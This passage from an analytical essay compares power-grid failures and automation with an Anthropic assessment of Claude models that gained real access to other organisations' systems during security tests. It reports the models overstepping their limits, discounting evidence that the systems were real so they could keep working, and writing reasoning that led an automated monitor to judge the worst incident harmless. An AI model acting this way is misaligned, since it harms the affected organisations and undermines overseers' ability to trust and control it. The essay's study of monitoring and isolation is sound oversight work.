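One recent case shows both differences. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. One model eventually recognised its mistake and stopped. When researchers re-ran another model's case, it stopped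 only after they gave it unambiguous evidence.

PJM's forecasters also misread an early sign when they attributed low load to the holiday. But neither of their explanations would have ended their work, whereas the models would have had to abandon the task if they had accepted that the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. If that is right, an agent's errors in unfamiliar conditions may tend to favour continuing the task, which is a different problem from a forecast that is too low.

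The errors also took much longer to find. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity, using an automated scan to select 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

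In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It later said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. In a test, the written reasoning also led an automated monitor to judge the most serious incident harmless. When separate copies of the model were given pieces of the same evidence without the preceding context, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This supports giving a checker different information from the system it checks. Researchers cannot rerun a storm, but they could rerun this case and vary what the model saw, so it provides better evidence than the grid inquiries can.

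Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it has arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. The tests ran without the safeguards used with its released models, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Some of the measures suit AI agents better than others do. Scoring by worst misses works poorly if nobody has a complete list of the misses. Limits fixed in advance look more promising, since Anthropic believes properly isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But someone has to verify that a limit works, because in these tests the isolation existed only in the instructions. Drills have the same weakness for agents as for grid staff. Anthropic had never run an exercise that combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

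The grid's closest counterpart to an AI agent is probably California's market software. It made commitments that other people relied on, and the fault in its safety check dated from 2014 but was found only after the 2020 outages. Quick feedback is therefore more typical of load forecasts than of grid software in general.

### When events move faster than people

Some events leave no time for human review. In May 2026 NERC issued its most serious type of industry alert over data centres and other large computing loads. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 MW of such load had dropped off the grid within seconds. NERC says this can happen faster than operators can respond. One view is that the remedy is more automation, and that additional reviewers would only slow the response.

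The record partly supports this view. People made several of the errors in these crises, including PJM's downward adjustment. In New Zealand, someone changed the list of companies, and the change distorted the limits. ERCOT expects automation to reduce manual errors. Another reason is the amount of material to check. Anthropic searched 481 million records, and a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them at one minute each. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

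Automation is easiest to justify where the response is simple. Grids already have switches that cut off load automatically when the frequency falls too far, and engineers can test them thoroughly because each follows a short rule based on a measurement. A learned model that chooses among many actions is much harder to test. Knuckey, writing in the trade press, fears that without guardrails the industry will import "stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism". The worry is reasonable for software that controls equipment, although demand and weather were never deterministic.

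Speed is a weaker argument for automation when choosing which power plants to run over a cold weekend. Staff have days to make that decision, so an hour of review does little harm. Automation can also fail in the emergency it was meant for, as Duke Energy's tool for rotating outages did in December 2022.

When an event lasts only seconds, people can still decide beforehand what the automatic system may do, how much load it may cut, and when staff should disable it. But they then have to foresee the conditions in which it will operate, which the designers of California's automatic check on exports failed to do.
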